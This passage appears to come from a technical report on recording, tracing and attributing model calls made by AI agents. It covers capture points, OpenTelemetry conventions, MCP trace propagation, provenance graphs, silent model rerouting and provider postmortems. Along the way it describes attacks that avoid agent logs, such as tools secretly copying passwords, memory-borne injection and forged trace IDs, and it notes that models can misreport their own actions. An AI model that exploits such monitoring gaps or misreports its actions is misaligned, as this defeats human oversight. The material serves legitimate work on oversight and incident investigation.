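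Some model calls start and end inside the provider's service. With hosted search, a customer sends one request, and the provider's model may write a query, read the results and search again before it answers. The customer's own tools record one request and one response, with whatever details of the search the provider chose to return. Wong and Chen (2026) point out in *ExecWeave* that recording on the customer's machine can establish that the request went out, but not what ran at the other end. The same limit applies when a remote tool server uses its own model.

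Hidden reasoning leaves even less of a record. Codex can log how many reasoning tokens a response used, according to Vaughan, so a company may learn that a model produced 8,000 tokens of reasoning before it deleted a file. The company can't tell from the count whether the model considered the user's instruction not to delete anything. A customer can store the encrypted summaries from OpenAI's compaction service and send them back in the next request, but can't check whether they preserved an instruction.

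The provider's servers may also hold information that affects a response but isn't in the request. While a model processes a prompt, the server stores intermediate results in a KV cache to avoid processing the same text again. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of agents that abandoned a line of work and returned to an earlier state. In 25 of 63 audited cases, leftover cache data from the abandoned work changed a protected decision, even though the discarded text was no longer in the prompt. Rebuilding the cache fixed the problem in every case.

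A perfect copy of a request can still be an incomplete record of what influenced the model. Shah and Kathrotia expect this mainly in sessions where the server keeps state between requests, not with ordinary caches that match exact text. They recommend that the harness record the cache's identifier or, if the provider doesn't reveal it, note that it is missing.

### The nine calls at each capture point

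Suppose the assistant in the nine-call example runs on a company's Linux server. The company has instrumented the main loop, operates a gateway and has attached eBPF probes to the standard TLS library. The "provider" column below refers to the company that supplies the main model.

| Call | How it runs | Application | Gateway | Operating system | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Router | A small model inside the harness | Yes | No | No | No |
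| 2. Safety classifier | The provider runs it on its own servers | No | No | No | Yes |
| 3. Main model | The main loop calls it through the gateway | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Page summary | An uninstrumented library uses the gateway | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Sub-agent, first call | A separate program contacts the provider directly with its own key | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 6. Sub-agent, second call | As for call 5 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
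| 7. Compaction | The main loop uses the provider's compaction service through the gateway | Yes, but the summary is encrypted | Yes, but the summary is encrypted | Yes, but the summary is encrypted | Yes |
| 8. Main model | As for call 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 9. Title | A background program in Rust uses the gateway to reach another AI company | No | Yes | No | No |
| **Total** | | **4 of 9** | **5 of 9** | **6 of 9** | **7 of 9** |

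The totals would differ for another product, but the reasons for the gaps are common. The application log and the gateway together record six of the nine calls. Recording at the operating system level adds the sub-agent's two calls, which might be the ones that restarted the server. Only the provider has a record of the safety classifier call.

The provider records the most calls but has the least information about their purpose. The sub-agent used a separate key, so nothing in the provider's record connects calls 5 and 6 to the user's question. The application could have recorded that the main model started the sub-agent to search for errors, but only if the sub-agent had sent its records to the same log. In general, recording close to the application can capture why a call was made, but one missing wrapper or setting is enough to lose the record. Recording close to the model is harder to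 bypass but captures less of that context.

### Combining the records

An application log contains what the software reported, which may differ from what happened on the machine. For example, a harness can log a command that never ran, and a tool can open files that don't appear in its result. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much an independent record from the operating system adds.

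In one study, researchers collected 4,047 agent sessions, some with planted attacks, and ran each in its own container, an isolated computing environment. They kept each session's application records (the prompt, the tool descriptions and the transcript) and a trace of the agent's requests to the operating system. They trained or prompted ten detectors to recognise the attacks and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

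XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, scored 0.750 on types of attack missing from its training data when it used operating-system records alone, and 0.850 when it also used the application's records. Seven of the ten detectors did best with both kinds of record. The other three did best with operating-system records alone, including a fine-tuned language model that had the highest score overall, 0.922.

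Which kind of record was more useful depended on the attack. When a tool secretly copied passwords into a log file, the average score was 0.586 with application records and 0.976 with operating-system records, because the copying never appeared in the transcript. When an attacker manipulated the text of retrieved documents, the score was 0.906 with application records and 0.703 with operating-system records. King and colleagues counted a session as an attack only if their records contained evidence of its effect, so the experiment can't measure how many attacks both kinds of record missed.

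Their set-up also made it easy to assign events to sessions, since each container held only one session. They exclude agents that share a machine without isolation, agents that were already running when recording started, and agents inside code editors and desktop applications. Many agents that employees use every day belong to one of these groups.

ExecWeave is designed to combine records without overstating how they are connected. It accepts evidence from the agent's software, a gateway, the program that runs a local model and the operating system, and it records the source of each item. When an agent reports that it ran a command, ExecWeave searches for a matching process within three seconds by default. It links the report to a process only if it finds exactly one match, because choosing between candidates could attribute a process to the wrong agent. It marks the link as an inference.

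This rule still fails when the recorder misses the real process and finds one that resembles it. Wong and Chen confirmed that ExecWeave can then make a false link. Their standard recorder is likely to miss processes because it takes snapshots at intervals, whereas eBPF probes respond to each event. With a snapshot every 20 milliseconds, the recorder detected processes that lasted about 16 milliseconds in 18 of 30 trials. With a snapshot every 500 milliseconds, it detected them in none of 30.

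It also increased the running time of three test workloads by a median of 62.3%, 85.2% and 408.8%. The largest increase was for a job that took less than a tenth of a second without the recorder and almost half a second with it, but the longest job also slowed, from about 4 seconds to 6.7. These percentages aren't directly comparable with those from the AgentSight tests, because these jobs only handled files and started processes, while much of the time in the AgentSight tests was spent waiting for a model.

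Wong and Chen also tested ExecWeave on one real run in which several agents used a model on the same machine. The agents' software reported four model requests and four responses, and the operating system independently recorded a connection to the program that ran the model. Calls to a local model would have bypassed a company gateway, but here they left evidence in two places. One run is not enough to show how often this works.

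### What the harness has to record between calls

Complete records of all nine calls would still leave out part of what happened, because the harness moves and changes information between one call and the next. Shah and Kathrotia list eight points at which it does so and propose a record for each:

| Step | What the harness does | What it should record |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Adds a tool result, web page or screenshot to the prompt | Where each piece came from, how far to trust it and a hash of its content |
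| Context assembly | Loads rule files, tool descriptions and stored memories | Hashes of these items and the decision to admit each memory |
| Compaction | Replaces the history with a summary | Which instructions and identifiers it kept or lost, and where to find the full history |
| Memory write | Saves information for later sessions | The source, the writer and the result of any check |
| Consolidation | Merges old notes | Which notes it merged or withdrew, and the authority behind the result |
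| Action | Runs a tool | The arguments, the approval and how many times the agent has used that approval |
| Rollback | Returns to an earlier state | Which saved versions it restored, and which effects had already taken place |
| Delegation | Gives a task to a sub-agent | The task, the information and permissions that went with it, and the result |

The count of approvals can expose a repeated action that tool logs can easily miss. Suppose a user approves one payment, the agent makes it, and the harness then rolls back to an earlier state after an error. If the restored history still includes the approval, the agent may pay again. Both payments would look authorised unless the harness stored the count where the rollback didn't affect it.

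Each record includes a hash of the one before it, so deleting or editing a record breaks the chain of hashes. The agent must not be able to write to the record store. The harness code writes the records instead of asking the model to, because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted.

Recording a step takes little time or storage. In 20,000 trials, the median recording time was between 12.5 and 22.1 microseconds for seven of the eight steps. Compaction took 81.6 microseconds because the harness has to compare the text before and after. The average record was 524 bytes, so a thousand records take up about half a megabyte, not counting stored transcripts and screenshots. Checking whether a summary kept an instruction in different words requires another model call, which takes far longer and which the harness should also record.

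In Shah and Kathrotia's simulated runs, a log of tool calls alone exposed 16.7% of the faults. Checks that needed no model call exposed 91.7%, nearly as many as the full scheme. The full records also identified the exact step at fault in 98.3% of the faulty runs, but this fell to 48.3% when they didn't show where each piece of text came from.

The scheme relies on the harness being trustworthy and on every transfer passing through it. An attacker who steers the agent onto a channel the harness doesn't log can still avoid being recorded.

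## Joining calls into one trace

A company that records all nine calls in the example may still have them in several logs, because different programs on different machines recorded them. To find out why the server restarted, an investigator would have to connect the sub-agent's calls to the user's question and to the model call that led to them. Tracing software makes these connections by giving each operation an identifier and passing that identifier to any operation it starts.

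### Trace, span and parent identifiers

Every span contains a trace ID, which it shares with all other spans from the same request, and a span ID of its own. Every span except the root also contains a parent ID, the span ID of the operation that started it. Spans can arrive in any order and from any machine, because the software that displays a trace only has to group them by trace ID and look up each parent.

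Within one program, the tracing library keeps the current span's identifiers in memory. When a program sends work to another program, it has to include them in the request. The usual way is a header called `traceparent`, from the web standard W3C's *Trace Context* (2021). W3C gives this example:

`00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01`

| Field | Length in hexadecimal characters | Value here | Meaning |
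|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 2 | `00` | The version of the format |
| Trace ID | 32 | `0af7…319c` | The whole trace; all zeros is invalid |
| Parent ID | 16 | `b7ad…3331` | The sender's current span; all zeros is invalid |
| Flags | 2 | `01` | Eight on-off settings. The 2021 standard uses only one, which shows whether the sender may have recorded the operation |

If the harness sends this header to the program that runs the sub-agent, that program creates a span with a new ID, such as `00f067aa0ba902b7`, and stores `b7ad6b7169203331` as the span's parent. When the program calls a model, it sends the same trace ID but puts `00f067aa0ba902b7` in the third field. Each header identifies only the sender's span, not the spans above it. A program that receives no header, or an invalid one, generates a new trace ID and starts a new trace.

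W3C also lets a gateway forward the header unchanged. The next program's span then attaches directly to the application's span, and the gateway doesn't appear in the tree. That matters if the gateway did more than forward the request, such as switch to a cheaper model.

### The nine calls as a tree

Suppose every program in the example recorded its work and passed the header on, including the provider that ran the safety classifier. The trace would contain 15 spans, nine of them for model calls. Two-digit numbers stand in for the span IDs here:

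```
01 handle request
├─ 02 chat                            (call 1, router)
├─ 03 chat                            (call 2, safety classifier)
├─ 04 invoke_agent assistant
│  ├─ 05 chat                         (call 3, main model)
│  ├─ 06 execute_tool fetch_page
│  │  └─ 07 chat                      (call 4, page summary)
│  ├─ 08 execute_tool start_helper
│  │  └─ 09 invoke_agent helper
│  │     ├─ 10 chat                   (call 5, sub-agent)
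│  │     ├─ 11 execute_tool search_files
│  │     └─ 12 chat                   (call 6, sub-agent)
│  ├─ 13 chat                         (call 7, compaction)
│  └─ 14 chat                         (call 8, main model)
└─ 15 chat                            (call 9, title)
```

If the sub-agent had restarted the server, the restart would appear as another `execute_tool` span under span 09. The investigator could follow the parent links from there through 09, 08 and 04 to the user's request in span 01.

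A parent link means that one operation started another. The main model's response in call 3 contained the requests for both tools, but the harness ran them, so spans 05, 06 and 08 are all children of span 04. The tree alone doesn't show which model response contained which tool request.

### The OpenTelemetry conventions for AI

The names in the tree, such as `chat` and `invoke_agent`, come from OpenTelemetry's "semantic conventions". These are shared names for operations and their attributes, so that one query can search spans from several products. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers model calls, retrieval and tools, and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers agents and workflows.

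| Span | What it covers | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | One request to a model | The operation name is usually `chat`, `text_completion` or `generate_content` |
| `retrieval` | A search of a document store or other data source | The query and the list of documents found are optional |
| `execute_tool` | One run of a tool | The tool's name and call ID are recommended; its arguments and result are optional |
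| `invoke_agent` (client) | A request to an agent that runs as a remote service | The caller writes this span; the remote agent's own steps need spans of their own |
| `invoke_agent` (internal) | A run of an agent in the same process as its caller | It has no server address |
| `invoke_workflow` | A process that coordinates several agents | Only software that can tell a workflow from an agent should report it |

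As an example of the last rule, OpenTelemetry says that CrewAI, a framework for teams of agents, should report workflow spans, while ADK, Google's agent framework, should not. Two products that make the same model calls can therefore produce differently shaped trees, so counting levels or agent spans is a poor way to compare them.

The only attributes OpenTelemetry requires on every inference span are the operation name and the provider. It also requires the requested model and a conversation ID when they are available, and an error type if the call failed. It recommends the response ID, the model that answered, the reason the model stopped and the token counts. The prompt, the response, the system instructions and the list of available tools are off by default, mainly because they are large and often sensitive.

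These defaults affect how well an investigator can connect a tool run to the model's request for it. The `execute_tool` span can hold the tool call's ID, but an inference span holds that ID only in its output messages, which are optional. When message capture is off, the investigator has to infer the connection from the order of the spans, which is easy in the nine-call example but harder when an agent runs ten tools at once.

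The conventions don't require developers to create a span for every call. OpenTelemetry notes that applications often run tools in their own code and encourages developers to instrument those tools by hand. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) explains that instrumenting each new AI framework and maintaining that instrumentation take substantial work. OpenTelemetry's engineers have tested a team of AI agents that writes the code, with a tool called Weaver to check the resulting spans. Checking the spans that a program sends can catch misnamed attributes but will miss any model call for which the program sent no span.

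### Marking a call as a title, router or compaction call

OpenTelemetry lists no operation name for titles, routing or compaction. Developers may use a custom name only when no standard name applies. A call that writes a title through a chat interface must therefore be named `chat`, as must a router or compaction call that uses a chat model, so all nine model calls in the tree have the same name. The comments in brackets are not part of any standard record.

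More recent versions add standard names for planning operations and for operations on an agent's memory, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), an article for the software company TrueFoundry. Compaction still has no standard name.

Developers can also mark a call's purpose by placing it under a span with a descriptive name, such as "compact history", or by giving an auxiliary agent a name such as "title-writer". Another option is to add a custom attribute, as Anthropic does when it labels Claude Code's compactions "compact". Private labels work well within one product, but a monitor that covers five products has to handle all five sets of labels.

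The harness could send the label to a gateway in baggage, a header for properties that an application defines. The harness would set a property such as "purpose=title", and the gateway would copy it into its own span. Both programs need code for this, because tracing software doesn't normally add baggage to spans on its own. W3C's *Distributed Tracing Working Group Charter* (2025) lists a standard format for baggage as a draft.

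If a call has no label, an investigator can guess its purpose from the response's length, the model and the timing. A short response from a small model just after a new chat's first answer is probably a title. A router's output is also short and comes from a small model, so the guess is least reliable when several auxiliary calls run close together.

### Whether the conventions are stable

Secondary sources disagree about whether OpenTelemetry's specification for AI traces is stable. The news site Business Tech Navigator reports that OpenTelemetry has released a stable version, while OpenObserve, a company that sells monitoring software, says that stability varies by area.

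OpenTelemetry's own documents mark the AI conventions as "Development", the least mature of its stages. Some of the confusion may come from the attribute tables, where general fields such as the error type and server address are stable but every field that begins with `gen_ai` is still in development. In June 2026 the project moved the AI conventions to a separate repository, which, according to Wang, still marked them as Development and had no official release as of August 21, 2026. The evidence is against the report of a stable release, and developers should expect further changes.

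OpenTelemetry earlier recommended that an agent span record which model answered. The later version of the same page drops this field from agent spans and leaves it to the inference spans. If an application records its agents but not their individual model calls, its trace may now show which model it requested but not which one answered.

OpenTelemetry also asks existing software to keep sending the old attribute names by default and to offer the new ones as a setting. A company can therefore have both sets of names in use at once. Older software stores the provider as `gen_ai.system` and newer software as `gen_ai.provider.name`, so a search for only one misses calls recorded under the other.

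Greptime (2026), a database company, considers it reasonable to build on the conventions now because the core ideas have settled. That is fair advice for a developer who would otherwise invent a private format, but searching for both sets of names is safer when counting model calls.

### Calls to tool servers

An agent that uses remote tools is harder to trace than one that runs its own tools. In a talk summarised in AI Engineer's *Tracing MCP Agents Across the Client–Server Boundary*, Alex Volkov describes an agent that fails after it gains tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Without a joined trace, its developer can't tell whether the fault is in the agent, the tool call or the remote server.

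Some MCP tool servers run on the user's machine and exchange text with the harness directly, so their messages have no web header to carry the trace identifiers. The Model Context Protocol project therefore puts the identifiers inside the message, in a field called `_meta`, using the same format as the web header. The server reads them and creates a span whose parent is the harness's tool call.

OpenTelemetry has separate conventions for MCP, which are also in development. They include attributes for the protocol version and the method, such as `tools/call`. A call to a remote tool can count as both an MCP request and an `execute_tool` operation, so careless instrumentation could record it twice. In *Align telemetry with OpenTelemetry MCP semantic conventions*, GitHub's coding agent Copilot (2026) made the protocol's C# toolkit check for an existing AI span around the request.

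The same field can connect completions that a tool server requests from the harness to the trace. The server would include its span ID in the request, and the harness would record the model call as a child of that span. The branch would run from the `execute_tool` span to the server's span and then to a `chat` span in the harness. An investigator could see that the tool server requested the model call, even though the harness made it.

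*Add basic OpenTelemetry tracing for client and server requests* (Kludex, 2026) added tracing support to the protocol's Python toolkit in March 2026. The new version records spans only if the developer using it has also set up tracing software.

### Where links break

Threads are a common cause of broken links inside a single program. Tracing libraries often attach the current span to the running thread or task. If the harness moves a model call to another thread without copying the identifiers, the library finds no parent and starts a new trace. A thread that still holds identifiers from its previous job can do more harm, because the call then appears in another user's trace.

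Queues need similar care. The program that adds a job may be doing other work by the time another program runs it, so the identifiers have to be stored with the job. Strands Agents' *strands.tools.mcp.mcp_instrumentation*, the documentation for an open-source agent toolkit, describes a wrapper that does this for MCP messages.

A queue can also combine jobs. If a memory system merges notes from 20 sessions in one model call, the call has 20 causes, but a span can have only one parent. OpenTelemetry also allows a span to link to spans in other traces, so the merging call can have its own trace with a link to each of the 20 sessions.

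A program that the agent starts on the same machine receives no web header. The harness can put the `traceparent` value in an environment variable, a named setting that a new program inherits. The program has to read that variable, and a short script that calls a model with an ordinary web request usually doesn't. The gateway may record the script's call, but it will start a new trace for it.

When a sub-agent runs on another machine, every server between it and the harness has to preserve the header. A company that receives the request may replace the trace ID. W3C permits this because a shared ID lets outsiders work out which requests belong together, but it asks companies to do it as little as possible. Even if the company keeps the trace ID, its spans normally go to its own storage, so the customer may have a single `invoke_agent` span for a task in which the remote agent made a hundred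 model calls.

Tool servers can lose the identifiers even when the harness sends them. Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*, the documentation for the protocol's Ruby toolkit, describes a case in which the tool doesn't receive `_meta`. The toolkit normally passes `_meta` as part of a larger set of values, but not if the developer stores those values in a different type of object. The tool still works, so nothing prompts the developer to look for a fault.

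Failures in the tracing code can be just as easy to miss. When Strands Agents can't add the identifiers to a tool call, it logs the error and makes the call anyway, so only someone who reads the error log will know why the trace is incomplete. Strands can also join the server's spans to the trace when the server runs in the same process, but with version 1 of the Python toolkit it has to patch private code to do this. According to Strands Agents, version 2 passes the identifiers without a patch.

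A monitor that reads each trace as soon as the root span ends will miss calls that start after the reply. In the example, the title call might start two seconds after the user sees the answer, so the monitor would miss it even if it had the right trace ID and parent. Reusing the trace ID makes less sense when another session reads a memory note three weeks later, because the trace would never be finished. The later session should have its own trace with a link to the span that wrote the note. The memory system must have stored that span's ID for this to work.

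### Finding and re-attaching orphaned spans

An orphaned span has a parent ID that matches no record. The cause is often ordinary: tracing software usually sends a span when the operation ends, so the children of a long operation arrive before it does. If the program crashes, the parent's record may never arrive. Losing the header has a different effect, as span 09 in the example shows:

| What happened | Trace ID of span 09 | Parent ID | How it looks |
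|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing went wrong | `0af7…` | 08 | The sub-agent appears under the tool call that started it |
| The record of span 08 was lost | `0af7…` | 08, which doesn't exist | The sub-agent is in the right trace but detached from the assistant |
| The sub-agent's program never received the header | A new one | None | The sub-agent's four spans form a separate trace |

A simple search for unmatched parent IDs finds the orphan but misses the separate trace, whose root, like any root, has no parent. The user's trace also looks normal, with 11 spans and seven model calls. The main clue is that span 08 started a sub-agent but has no agent beneath it. In the separate trace, the clue is that the root is a helper, which users don't start directly.

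The investigator can re-attach the orphan by creating a placeholder for span 08 and looking for where it fits. Suppose the assistant's records stop at 10:02:06 and resume at 10:02:20, and the sub-agent ran from 10:02:07 to 10:02:19. If no other agent was waiting at the time, the placeholder belongs under the assistant. Clocks on different machines can disagree by more than a second, so timing alone is weak evidence in a busy trace.

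Joining the separate trace requires some other shared value. A conversation ID works if both programs recorded the same one, though a sub-agent may have its own. If the company stores message text, the task description in call 3's output should match the start of call 5's input. Operating system records may also show which process started the sub-agent. Any link made this way is an inference, and ExecWeave's single-match rule is a sensible safeguard when an agent starts several sub-agents with nearly identical tasks.

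An application and a gateway may each record the same model call under different span IDs. If both stored the provider's response ID, the investigator can match the two records and count them as one call. A call that timed out may have no response ID, so retries are harder to match.

An unbroken chain of identifiers doesn't prove that the trace is correct, because the header doesn't show who wrote it. W3C warns that an attacker could forge colliding trace IDs and make the monitoring data unusable. A malicious tool server could also return a different branch's identifiers when it requests a completion, which would put the model call in the wrong place in the trace. The harness can prevent this by checking that the identifiers match the tool call it is waiting for.

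### Information that moves outside the tree

Even an intact tree leaves out much of how information moved. In the example, call 8 used the summary that call 7 produced, but the two spans are siblings with no link between them. The investigator can guess the connection because there was only one compaction and call 8 was the next model call after it.

Calls are harder to join when agents communicate through files. Suppose one agent writes "the test server is safe to restart" in a shared notes file, and the next day another user's agent reads the note and restarts a server. Neither agent started the other, so each has its own trace. Both traces are complete, but the second may show only that the agent read the file, not who wrote the sentence. The October 2025 attack on an Amazon Bedrock agent crossed between sessions in a similar way, through the agent's memory.

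A provenance graph covers this by treating pieces of data as well as operations as nodes. In PROV, a W3C standard from 2013, the data are "entities" and the operations are "activities". One kind of link shows that an activity used an entity, and another that an activity generated one. A file can have many readers and a model call can have many inputs, so the result is a graph rather than a tree. For the Bedrock attack it would include this path:

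```
web page → summary call → memory note → later model call → tool call that sent the data
```

The memory note connects the two sessions. The graph has to identify the exact version of the note, usually by a hash, because the file may have changed since. OpenTelemetry's `retrieval` span can partly help by listing the documents that a search returned, but the list is optional, and its standard fields are a document ID and a relevance score. If someone edits a document afterwards, its ID leads to the edited text instead of the text the search returned.

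The harness can build the graph by recording a hash whenever it adds text to a prompt or writes to memory, as Shah and Kathrotia propose. This method will miss a file that a script reads without going through the harness. An operating-system tool such as AgentLoupe can record that access, but its record doesn't show which part of the file reached the model. Using both brings back the problem of matching records from different programs.

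Provenance graphs tend to include too many links. A language model receives its whole prompt at once, so it is safest to assume that everything in the prompt could have affected the output. If an agent reads 30 files and then writes five, the graph contains 150 possible dependencies, most of them irrelevant. Any agent that later reads one of the five files is linked to all 30 sources. Security researchers call this dependency explosion, and it can leave an investigator with a graph that connects almost everything to everything else.

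More detailed records help, such as which passages of a file the harness put in the prompt. To test whether a passage mattered, the investigator can remove it and run the model call again. Because a model can give different answers to the same prompt, the investigator needs to compare repeated runs with and without the passage. The test also requires the full original prompt and the same version of the model, which the provider may have replaced or withdrawn.

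## Recording which model, agent and person stood behind a call

A complete trace can show that a sub-agent restarted the server and which request started the sub-agent. It may not show which model version the sub-agent used, what instructions the company had written for it, or who had the authority to order a restart. Attribution means establishing these facts for each call, but many traces include only some of the fields it requires.

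| Field | What it establishes | Where it usually comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Requested model | Which model the harness asked for | The request |
| Responding model | Which exact version wrote the response | The response |
| Provider and server group | Which company ran the model, and on which of its machines | The gateway and the provider |
| System prompt | Which standing instructions the developer gave the model | A hash in the record, plus a stored copy of the text |
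| Harness version and settings | Which code built the prompt and ran the tools | The harness |
| Subsystem | Whether the call was a compaction, a title or something else | The harness |
| Agent, instance and parent agent | Which agent made the call, in which process, and which agent started it | The harness or the operating system |
| Credential | Which key or login the request used | The gateway, which should store the key's name and never the key |
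| Principal | The person or organisation on whose authority the agent acted | The company's login system |

Fields that software fills in can still be wrong. OpenTelemetry warns that the provider name recorded by a tracing library may not match the company that ran the model. Many hosting services accept requests in OpenAI's format, so the library may label a call "openai" when another company's model answered it. The server address and the two model names can help identify the real provider.

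### When another model answers

The requested and responding models often differ for a harmless reason. An application may request `gpt-4` and get a response from `gpt-4-0613`, because the short name stands for whichever version is current. If the log contains only the short name, nobody can tell a year later which version responded.

Other switches matter more, such as one OpenAI began testing in September 2025, which moved ChatGPT users to a different model when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the switch applied to one message at a time and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to The Decoder, users found that some messages went to a variant called "gpt-5-chat-safety". TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that users couldn't turn the switching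 off and that it wasn't particularly clear when it happened.

Asking the model to identify itself is a poor substitute for a record. Because the routing chose a model for each message, the answer applies to one message at most, and an investigator can't use it to learn which model handled a message three weeks earlier.

In February 2026 a user discovered a similar switch in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, because the response did contain the model's name. The user noticed that the agent had become slower and felt different, turned on detailed logs, and found GPT-5.2 answering in a session set to GPT-5.3-Codex, according to the user's Hacker News post, *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026). The likely cause was a check for suspicious cybersecurity work. *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes a plan to notify users whom these checks had rerouted.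 *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026) reports that the notices existed by April 2026 and that repeated flags could lead OpenAI to reroute every request from an account.

Services also switch models because of cost and reliability. The Decoder reported that in 2025 ChatGPT moved users from GPT-5 Thinking to a smaller model after 3,000 messages in a week. In July 2026 GitHub automatically rerouted requests for GPT-5.3 Codex while the model's provider was returning errors (GitHub, 2026). Rerouting during an outage can send a request to a different model or to another provider of the same model, so a log needs to record both the model and the provider.

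### What Anthropic now discloses about fallbacks

When a safety classifier blocks a request in Anthropic's apps and another model takes over, the app displays a notice and labels the answer with the model that wrote it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the classifiers also check memory, files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a switch. Automatic switching is on by default in the apps, but developers who use the programming interface (API) have to turn it on.

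An API response names the model that produced it, and Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes two further records. A "fallback" block in the response marks the point where one model took over from another, and a list called `usage.iterations` has an entry for each attempt. A developer who stores only part of this can still misattribute calls or lose some of them:

- **Tokens.** In Anthropic's example, Claude Fable 5 declines a request with 535 input tokens, and Claude Opus 4.8 then answers it with 412. The main token count covers only the second attempt, so a log that stores that count alone includes 412 of 947 input tokens, or 44%.
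- **Later turns.** For about an hour after a fallback, Anthropic may send later requests in the conversation straight to the second model. These responses contain no fallback block, because no model declined anything. A search for fallback blocks therefore finds the first switched answer and misses the rest.
- **Streaming.** When the API sends a response piece by piece, the first piece names a model. If that model's answer is cut off partway through and another model finishes it, the name in the first piece is wrong for the rest of the text.

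Researchers who test models need this information as much as investigators do, because without it a test score may combine the work of two models. UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, part of the documentation for the testing tool Inspect, explains that Inspect records which model served each response.

### Changes that the model's name doesn't show

Even when the requested model answers a call, it may not behave as expected. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards designed to weaken, without telling the user, some answers to requests about developing advanced AI models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After a day of criticism, the company apologised and said it would make the safeguards visible. Its API now has a refusal category for this kind of request.

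While the safeguard was covert, a customer's log would have contained the correct model name next to a weakened answer. Only Anthropic could have recorded the intervention. Customers can compare the model they requested with the one that responded, but a match doesn't rule out that the provider interfered with the answer.

The harness can also change behaviour while the model stays the same. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product:

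| Dates in 2026 | Change | Field that would identify affected calls |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | The default reasoning effort dropped from high to medium | Effort setting |
| 26 March to 10 April | A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour | Harness version, and a hash of the full input |
| 16 to 20 April | A new system prompt line limited the length of messages and final answers | Hash of the system prompt |

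The changes reached different users on different dates, so together they looked like a general decline. In one of Anthropic's later tests, the system prompt line lowered two models' scores by 3%. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the deletion bug, partly because two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. One of them, a change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. A record of the harness therefore needs to include the active experiments as well as the version number.

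With these fields, an engineer could have compared complaints from before and after each change, or complaints from high-effort and medium-effort sessions. The model name and version would not have helped, because Anthropic's models and the servers that ran them had not changed.

### The misrouted requests of August 2025

In an earlier episode, the model and the prompt were both right, but the request went to the wrong machine. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025:

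| Fault | Dates in 2025 | What users experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a coming version with a 1-million-token context window | From 5 August; Anthropic began to roll out a fix on 4 September | Worse answers, often throughout a conversation |
| Servers with Google's TPU chips had a wrong setting | 25 August to 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code |
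| New code for choosing the next token triggered a hidden compiler fault | Late August to 12 September | Erratic answers, with the same prompt working once and failing the next time |

The misrouting first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread work across its servers, which sent more requests to the wrong ones. The misrouted share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI.

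About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The share of users affected was much larger than the share of requests because each user sends many requests. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 requests would have about a 30% chance of at least one misroute (1 − 0.992⁴⁵).

In practice the chances weren't independent, because Anthropic's routing was "sticky". Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too. Some users had a long run of poor answers while others noticed nothing, which made the complaints seem to contradict each other.

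Anthropic gives several reasons why the diagnosis took so long. Its tests didn't detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The three faults caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. The company also didn't immediately connect a sharp rise in complaints on 29 August with that day's change to its servers.

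The most useful addition would have been the server group, stored with every request and linked to every complaint. The responding model's name wouldn't have helped, because it was correctly "Sonnet 4" on both kinds of server. Suppose users had complained about 200 Sonnet 4 answers in the worst hour, and 100 of those answers came from the 16% of requests on the wrong servers. The complaint rate for those requests would have been just over five times the rate for the others, and an engineer could have found this without reading any conversations.

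Anthropic calculated the affected shares afterwards, so it probably already had routing records. It seems to have lacked a quick way to trace a complaint to the request's route, and from there to a recent change. The chip type and configuration version would similarly have pointed to the second fault.

The third fault would have been harder to find in any record because it depended on how many requests a server processed together and even on whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. The second and third faults never affected Bedrock or Vertex AI, so a customer who logged the platform could have contributed one clue, that the same model was fine elsewhere.

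### Two sub-agents, one key and a deleted file

Knowing which system produced a response doesn't tell you who it was working for. Suppose two employees, Ana and Ben, use the same company assistant. Ana asks it to list the old spreadsheets in a shared folder, and Ben asks it to delete the duplicates. The assistant starts a sub-agent for each of them, and both sub-agents use the assistant's key to call the model and access the file server. Soon afterwards, a sales forecast disappears from the folder.

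The company's logs contain only the first three columns of this table:

| Time | Log | Record | What actually happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:03:04 | Gateway | Model response, key 7 | The model asked Ben's sub-agent to delete `forecast.xlsx` |
| 14:03:10 | Gateway | Model response, key 7 | The model asked Ana's sub-agent to list the folder |
| 14:03:12 | File server | Delete `forecast.xlsx`, key 7, success | Ben's sub-agent deleted the file on its second attempt |

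Both sub-agents used the same key, so it can't show which one made the deletion. An investigator might then check the five seconds before the deletion, find only a model response from Ana's sub-agent, and blame the wrong agent and employee. A 30-second window would include both sub-agents' responses but wouldn't show which one led to the deletion.

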